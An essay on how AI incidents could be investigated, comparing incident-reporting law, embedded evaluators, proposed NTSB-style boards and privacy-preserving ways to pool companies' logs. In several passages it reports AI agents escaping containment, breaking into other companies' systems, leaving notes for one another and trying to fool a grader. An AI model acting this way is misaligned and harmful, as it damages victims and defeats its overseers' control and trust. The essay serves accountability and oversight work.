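In 2021, US President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, an attempt to do for computer security what the NTSB does for transport. Its first members, a mix of officials and industry experts, joined in February 2022. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the board had no subpoena power and relied on "voluntary cooperation". It also couldn't choose its own cases, which only the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could assign.

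The board completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a Chinese-linked group's theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's systems. The third shows that a review can reach harsh findings even when cooperation is voluntary. Rosenzweig (2026) recalls in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and criticised the company for learning of the theft from a customer. But Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate, because the victims included the US government, an important customer. A company with no government contracts might have refused.

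In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all 15 members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone networks (Krebs on Security, 2025), and nobody finished the investigation. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory boards that week, not just this one (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025).

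The board still had no members when the outages of November 2026 began. Microsoft wrote its own post-mortem, the National Security Agency issued a brief statement, and the Federal Aviation Administration investigated its failure alongside L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing the router. Hanson found that no federal agency had published an account covering all the outages, which would be needed to test for a common cause. Even a fully staffed board might not have produced one. It could have taken the case, because its definition of an incident was based on harm and did not require an attacker, but it had never reviewed an accidental outage.

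Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked for a review of the board's structure before anyone revived it, because nothing prevented conflicts of interest. His objection is reasonable, since board members may work for competitors or customers of the company under review. Parties to an NTSB investigation also have conflicts of interest, but they don't vote on the cause.

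### What AI law requires

Laws about AI incidents mostly oblige companies to report. The table compares the main ones.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Analysis of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | The provider must investigate |
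| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable models | The model's developer | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", described below | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours | None |

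The first row has little effect yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. It usefully requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. OpenAI's responders destroyed evidence relevant to such an evaluation on 4 July 2026, when they rebuilt the compromised service and so cleared the agents' first message board. They had a good reason to rebuild it quickly, so a practical rule would let responders make repairs after taking a copy.

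The second row covers models that the Act treats as posing a systemic risk, a class that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI has reported its agents' edits to a German wiki under the EU's rules, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

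For a root cause, the code only requires the developer to describe the outputs of its model that led to the incident and what contributed to them, such as the inputs and any safeguard failures. Each report covers one model, so it would miss a loop like the Amazon booksellers'.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Act's exemption for research and testing before a system or model reaches the market may hinder such investigations. But the exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world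 conditions, and one could argue that a test became one when the agents started breaking into other companies' computers.

California sets a much higher threshold. Its critical safety incidents are: (1) tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury; (2) loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; (3) a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage; and (4) a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody, so a duty to report it would have depended on the fourth category. OpenAI's agents tried to fool the grader, but whether that qualifies is open to dispute. A report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and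 whether the incident involved internal use. The public sees an anonymised annual summary.

### One accident, three companies

Suppose a hospital chain's purchasing agent, a drug wholesaler's pricing agent and a trucking company's routing agent deal with one another for two days. The purchasing agent orders early because prices are rising, and the pricing agent raises prices because orders are rising. The routing agent sends trucks wherever delivery pays best. Three small hospitals run out of an antibiotic, and five patients are seriously harmed. Each agent followed its instructions and broke no law, and each ran on a different developer's model.

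Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, probably nobody has to report, because buying stock, setting prices and planning routes aren't on the list of high-risk uses. If they were, each provider would have to report once it saw a reasonable likelihood that its own system had caused the harm, but it would see only what its own system did. The reports would at least all go to the authority in the country where the harm occurred, which could demand all three sets of logs.

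The rules for models do cover indirect harm to health, so all three developers might have to report. But they would first have to learn of the harm, and a developer can see the requests that its model received but not the empty shelf in a hospital. If they reported it, the Commission could demand more evidence from them. It couldn't use its powers over models to get the wholesaler's price history or the haulier's bookings, because those companies didn't develop the models.

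The law in California and New York does not cover this case. Nobody lost control of a model, since each did as instructed, and five injuries are too few to count as a catastrophe. Even if the law did cover it, the state office that receives incident reports would have no power to collect the companies' records.

The Cyber Safety Review Board could have asked all three companies for their records if someone had assigned it the case, but any of them could have refused. That leaves the courts. A patient who sued all three companies in the United States could force them to disclose documents, and might become the only outsider able to compare the records. But the case could end in a confidential settlement, and the patient's lawyers would have been looking for someone to blame even if no one was at fault.

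### Access by invitation

Researchers have tried to fill these gaps through voluntary agreement. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. It had documented 44 such incidents in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wants answered, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether copies of the model had colluded, and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause.

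METR wants investigators to be able to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, read complete traces, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also have a model trained without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The three investigators who examined OpenAI's agents in August could neither run the main model nor study its training. However, METR designed its proposal around one developer's models, and in the hospital example the training of each model might be irrelevant.

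Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees can use internal tools at Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can require certain redactions.

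Those redactions can be extensive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up research at the company, says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose this and to list what it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't check the reasoning. This is a serious defect in a root cause analysis, because its conclusion depends on evidence that rules out other explanations.

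Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR itself acknowledges its staff's close social ties to people at AI companies. The comparison does fail on authority, since a bank can't remove its supervisors. But METR's report on the redactions is some evidence that a body without legal power can still slightly embarrass the company it evaluates.

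OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

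The terms matter more than the number of assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the agreements, but concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might leave Apollo unable to reach an answer.

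Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's conditions. Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI approves its staff and decides whether to grant it more access, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Nearly all the agents on the July message board were copies of such a model, so an investigator bound by these terms could have told the public almost nothing about them.

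The table compares the bodies on the five points.

| Body | Power to compel | Independence | Technical access | Protection from blame | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Subpoenas | High, though the parties lend experts | Wreckage, recorders, tests | Damages suits can't use its reports | Required |
| European grid panel | None over power stations | Mostly grid operators and regulators | Whatever companies supply | Leaves liability to national authorities | Required |
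| Cyber Safety Review Board, to January 2025 | None | Government chose members and cases | Whatever companies supplied | No power to punish | Published three reviews |
| European Commission | Orders and fines, for developers of models | A regulator | Can test models | None; it also imposes the fines | Not required for incident reports |
| METR at Anthropic | None | Separate nonprofit, but a guest | Employee-like | No power to punish | Yes, after redaction |
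| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | None | Separate, with a scope that OpenAI agreed | Selected models and records | No power to punish | Yes, after redaction |

In AI, the body that can compel evidence is also the one that punishes, and the people with the deepest technical access have it only with the company's permission. American politicians and prosecutors have the same problem as the Commission. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records of the incidents and warned that it might have broken the law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. A Senate subcommittee sent the company 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October (IAPP). The attorneys general were right to have the records preserved, but a company that receives such a letter will have its lawyers review every later answer.

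### Should there be a standing board?

Two bills would each create an investigative body modelled roughly on the NTSB. CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill, which proposes a five-member board with subpoena power and its own engineers and forensic experts. The board would also study near misses, and it would not assign fault. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 17 November, would place a board inside CISA. Both bills are in committee, and any bill that doesn't pass by 3 January would have to be reintroduced. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records (DW).

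Supporters first argue that no one else can do the job. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that everyone known to have examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

For emergent failures there is a stronger argument, which comes from arithmetic. Suppose that each company involved in a failure agrees to share its records 80% of the time. With one company, the investigator gets the full record 80% of the time. With three it is

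0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

and with ten, 11%. The 80% is invented, and companies don't decide independently, since one refusal makes the next easier. But however willing companies are, voluntary cooperation works worst for exactly the failures that involve many of them.

A standing body can also notice connections between separate cases. In summer 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real company during a test. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that this incident and the first three that Anthropic disclosed involved the same mistake by a contractor, Irregular, which had given the models internet access. This common cause came to light because both companies chose to name it, but a body that received both files would have found it even if they hadn't.

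There are also good arguments against a board. Air accident investigators can compare a flight with settled standards for how aircraft should behave. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet "audit" AI companies against comparable standards, because the methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are immature. She would rather have companies publish the evidence so that everyone can argue about it. This is a stronger argument against certifying models as safe than against investigating accidents, because investigations can help to develop the missing theory. Investigators began to examine crashed aircraft before there were settled theories of metal fatigue, and their work helped to produce them. Still, a single official explanation can discourage rival ones, as the flash crash suggests, so a board ought to release its data along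 with its conclusions.

Some Republicans see no need for new law and complain that the government isn't enforcing the laws it has, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Existing regulators handled the flash crash, and the CFTC could see every E-mini trader's account without asking permission. A new board would add little in markets like that one. It would be more useful where agents cross from one regulator's jurisdiction into another's, as the agents of the hospital, the wholesaler and the haulier did.

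A board without a large computing budget would depend on the company under investigation, as the August inquiry did when OpenAI provided its computing. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish an investigation, and by then a company may have retired the model. A board could order companies to preserve a model and its records on the first day, then decide later whether to investigate.

The wording of the board's mandate may matter most. According to CyberScoop, Markey's board would review hacks led by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. The hospital example, the flash crash and the Spanish blackout did not involve hacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board's definition, which was based on harm, would suit emergent failures better.

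### Inquiries across borders

Even a strong national board would have no power over companies abroad. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, told his government only on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. That was a delay of at least ten days, twice as long as the EU's code allows for reporting a cybersecurity breach. Australia could question its own agency, but the traces that explained the agents' behaviour were in the United States.

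Countries have agreed in advance who leads an aviation accident investigation. Under ICAO's rules, the country where the accident happens leads, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. Germany therefore led the Überlingen inquiry, and Russia, Bahrain and the United States had a right to take part. Governments could adopt a similar rule for AI agents, under which the country that suffers the harm would lead the investigation and the home countries of the companies that developed and ran the agents would help obtain the records.

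The analogy is imperfect because wreckage falls in the country that investigates. Germany therefore began with most of the physical evidence, while a country harmed by foreign AI agents may begin with little more than its own server logs. Harm may also occur in a dozen countries at once, or in none in particular, as when agents drive down a price on a world market. Countries have treaties for obtaining evidence abroad, but these mostly serve criminal cases. To get the logs quickly, a government might have to open a criminal investigation, and witnesses would then be less willing to talk because the inquiry would no longer be separate from blame.

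Governments don't always need a treaty to share evidence. The United States and Canada set up their joint inquiry within a day of the 2003 blackout. They had suffered the same failure on a shared grid, they trusted each other, and each held evidence that the other needed. In an inquiry into AI agents from rival countries, each country would also hold evidence that the other needed, but they would not trust each other or have suffered the same failure on a shared system.

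## How can evidence be pooled without exposing secrets?

Companies with nothing to hide may still have good reasons to keep their records private. In the drug shortage at the three hospitals, lawyers for the injured patients would want anything the wholesaler gave to investigators. The wholesaler's price history would show competitors how its pricing agent works, and if several wholesalers pooled their prices, antitrust regulators might suspect them of price fixing. Sharing the hospital chain's records could identify patients and breach privacy law. All three companies' logs would help an attacker, because they show what each agent will accept and from whom. No single remedy covers all these risks, because a promise not to punish anyone doesn't protect a trade secret, and encryption doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its files.

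### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC's investigators had no single database of orders when they examined the flash crash. On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which covers US shares and options. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), exchanges and brokers report where each order began, each time one firm passed it to another, and every change, cancellation and trade. The database links these reports, so an investigator can follow an order from start to finish. Before it existed, regulators had to merge records in different formats, and some records had no common field for matching them.

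Building it took 14 years. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a plan in 2016. The database began operating in 2020, and the exchanges declared it complete in July 2024. The planners expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database received 154 trillion in 2024. Judge Brasher (2025) pointed out in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* that the exchanges had spent $518 million on it by the end of 2022, about eight times the SEC's highest estimate. The annual budget reached $248 million in 2025 and fell to $156 million for 2026, roughly a dollar per million records at the 2024 volume.

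Personal data caused as much trouble as cost did. The original plan required brokers to report their customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The SEC dropped the requirement for Social Security numbers and full dates of birth in 2020, and for Americans' names and addresses in February 2025. In January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete the names and addresses they already held. Each customer still has a coded identifier, which lets an investigator see that orders at two brokers came from the same person. Regulators can find out who that person is by asking the brokers through an older system. Companies that pool agents' logs could copy this compromise, since an investigator usually needs to know that two actions had the same author before needing the author's name.

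It hasn't satisfied the critics. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The association also pointed to a leak of the SEC's case files (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls*). The civil liberties group NCLA argues that the database violates the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and is suing to abolish it. In February a judge put that case on hold until at least July 2026.

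In another case, a federal appeals court struck down the database's funding arrangement in July 2025. The SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their whole share of the cost to brokers, and had not updated its estimates from 2016. Judge Brasher expressly left open whether the database itself is lawful. The SEC approved a replacement on 16 March 2026, according to the database's website (CAT NMS Plan, 2026). For two years, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange will each pay a third of the database's cost for each trade (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Opponents challenged the replacement eight days after its approval.

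On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database and run it with money from Congress. SIFMA, the main securities industry association, had asked for this in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The database works, but it is unclear who will own it or pay for it, or whether the courts will allow it to continue.

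If share prices collapsed today as they did in 2010, the SEC's staff could see which firms had withdrawn their orders in each share and who had sold at the one-cent quotes, without first combining dozens of sets of records. They could also see cancelled orders, the kind of evidence that exposed Navinder Sarao's spoofing. But they wouldn't find Sarao's own orders, because he traded E-mini futures and the database covers only shares and options. To connect the two markets, they would have to join the database to the futures exchange's records. The database also doesn't record why a program sent an order.

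### Why pilots and airlines contribute

Aviation has pooled much of its evidence voluntarily. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

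The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976 they have reported to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA's staff may call a pilot with questions before they remove the names and add the report to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

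Airlines have their own programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which began in 2007. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, combines data from the airlines' flight recorders with crews' reports and FAA records. The participants have agreed not to use the data to punish anyone or to rank airlines. Each airline can compare its rate of, say, badly judged approaches with the combined rate for all participants, which it could not calculate alone. It also learns of dangers at airports where its own crews have not yet had trouble.

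Both programmes are better at revealing hazards than at explaining a particular accident. Once NASA has removed a pilot's name from a report, nobody can ask that pilot a follow-up question. The number of reports also depends on pilots' willingness to report, so a rise doesn't prove that flying has become more dangerous. To investigate accidents, the United States relies on the NTSB, which can issue subpoenas.

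AI companies would be harder to persuade. The FAA can offer pilots a waiver because it controls the penalty. If an AI company reports that its agents broke into someone's computers, it may hear from the European Commission, 15 state attorneys general and the victim's lawyers, and no agency can promise leniency on behalf of all of them.

### What AI databases and agreements leave out

Several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from the press. The AI Incident Database has done so since 2020, and the OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news stories. The OECD entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* shows how little an investigator can learn from such a source. Its AI-generated text describes breaches at the companies Hugging Face and Modal and lists economic and reputational harm, but classifies the case as a hazard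 rather than an incident on the grounds that no harm has occurred. The entry doesn't include logs, times or the number of agents involved.

Databases like these can help people find similar cases and ideas for hypotheses, but they contain too little information to test an explanation. They also miss incidents that the press never reported. For example, OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another in May 2026, when no reporter could yet have written about it.

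The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Amazon and Meta had joined by then. The agreement is useful when one developer finds a weakness that others probably share. But the members are model developers, and most companies that deploy agents don't belong. The hospital chain, the wholesaler and the haulier would all have been outside the agreement. The members also decide what to share, and the public doesn't see it.

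### Three ways to combine records

The simplest way to pool records is to give them all to a trusted custodian, as exchanges and brokers do with the Consolidated Audit Trail. Investigators can then ask any question, including ones nobody anticipated when the custodian collected the data, which matters a great deal for emergent failures. But one theft or court order can expose all the records.

Alternatively, companies can keep their records and each run the same query from the investigator on their own computers. They return only the answer, such as the number of rush orders their agent placed each minute. This requires companies to store their data in compatible formats. A dishonest company could run the query on an altered copy, though an outsider who holds fingerprints of the original log could detect that. Answers can also leak secrets when combined. For example, subtracting the total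 for nine companies from the total for those nine and a tenth reveals the tenth company's figure.

The third way is to calculate with masked values, so that the investigator learns the result without seeing the inputs. Suppose three brokers, A, B and C, want to know how many thousand shares their agents sold in total in an hour, but none will reveal its own count. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 999, which one broker adds to its own count and the other subtracts. A and B choose 317, A and C choose 461, and B and C choose 852. Each broker keeps only the remainder after dividing its result by 1,000, so −1,303 becomes 697.

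| Broker | True number | Masks | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | + 317 + 461 | 818 |
| B | 25 | − 317 + 852 | 560 |
| C | 10 | − 461 − 852 | 697 |
| **Total** | **75** | **0** | **2,075, or 75 after removing thousands** |

Each published number was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, so by itself it reveals nothing about the broker's real number. The masks cancel in the total. If A and B share their numbers, though, they can subtract them from the total to find C's, so the method needs enough participants who don't conspire. It also can't detect false entries. If a broker drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel, but practical versions let the others recover those masks.

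### Joint movement in a total

A series of totals can show whether companies' agents tend to act together, although nobody sees what any one company did. When agents act independently, some buy while others sell, and their actions partly cancel. When they act alike, the total swings much more. For n firms whose daily trades all have the same variance s² and the same correlation r with one another,

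variance of the total = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Each firm can make its own variance equal to 1 by dividing its trades by their usual size before masking them. With ten firms, the variance of the total would then be 10 if they acted independently and 100 if they moved in perfect step. If the variance turns out to be 55,

55 = 10 × (1 + 9r), so r = 0.5

If the correlations differ from pair to pair, r is their average.

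The estimate needs a fair amount of data. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives an approximate relative standard error of √(2/T) for the variance after T days, if the days are independent and the totals follow a bell curve. After 250 trading days that error is about 9%, and an r of 0.5 is known give or take 0.05. After 20 days, the margin for r is 0.19. To get enough data on a failure that lasted one afternoon, investigators would need totals for every minute, but successive minutes are rarely independent.

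### A test on simulated wealth advisers

Kohli applied this idea to AI agents that manage people's savings. The paper simulates thousands of days of trading by agents that run on a few language models, hold 5% of the market in the main case, and check each client's risk every day. Half of the agents sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve a client's holdings after a loss of 15%. In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use. At that level of concentration, the agents' opinions about shares were about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients the agents served.

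In the simulations, agents with the same opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, so their shared opinions didn't cause market-wide crashes. Their automatic selling rules pushed the whole market down by responding to the same signals at the same time. On the worst 1% of occasions, the agents' trading lowered prices over five days by at least 1.4% when they held 5% of the market and 2.2% when they held 15%. Spreading the same opinions across ten equal providers made no measurable difference. Combining varied selling thresholds, slower sales and a cap on the agents' daily trading reduced the worst falls by 63%. Concentration did matter when a single provider's model misread the news. Such an error lowered prices by 1.05% if the provider served 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers.

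Kohli also tested what a regulator could forecast from totals. In 240 simulated economies with different settings, Kohli used measures from the first half of the period to predict the worst falls in the second half. The correlation between agents' trades explained about 1% of the variation in those falls. A "fragility index", which combines the variation in the agents' total trading, the volatility of prices and an estimate of how far a given sale moves prices, explained 56%. So regulators can measure correlation from masked totals and still learn little about the danger, because agents whose trades are closely matched do little harm if they trade small amounts.

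The index succeeds partly because Kohli derived it from the same rule that sets prices in the simulations. The simulated agents also follow fixed formulas rather than language models, and they trade only 20 shares. The results show that a useful warning signal could be calculated from totals, but its accuracy in a real market is unknown.

Protecting privacy had little effect on accuracy in the simulations. Kohli added random noise to each total so that no one could work out a single client's trades. Even with the strictest privacy setting and only 100,000 clients, the estimated number of independent investors was typically off by 0.2%. The noise had a greater effect on an automatic limit on trading. It triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days with 100,000 clients, but on no extra days with ten million.

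### What totals hide

Totals can also hide coordination. If five of ten firms' agents always buy when the other five sell, the total is always zero and the formula gives r = −1/9. That looks like near-independence, even though each agent always moves with four others and against the remaining five. An investigator could find the two groups by asking for a separate total for each, but would have to guess which firms belonged to which group, and totals protect each firm less as the groups get smaller.

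Daily totals also omit the order of events. If one agent sells at 10:00 and nine others copy it within five minutes, the day's total is the same as if all ten had sold after reading the same false report. Totals for each minute would show one sale followed by nine, but not which agent sold first. They also wouldn't include the messages that might have persuaded the others to sell.

Companies don't need to exchange logs first to find out whether their agents interacted. On 16 July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could have published fingerprints of its stolen credentials. OpenAI could then have checked its agents' files for matches, and might have found the link before 20 July. Publishing fingerprints is safe for long random passwords but not for anything guessable, such as an IP address. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every one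 and find which address matches a published fingerprint.

Private set intersection is a better method for guessable identifiers. Each company scrambles its own list with a secret key, the companies swap lists, and each scrambles the other's list with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so an identifier on both lists ends up as the same value, and neither company can read the rest of the other's list. A match shows only that the two sets of agents had something in common, so someone still has to read the traces to find out what they did to each other.
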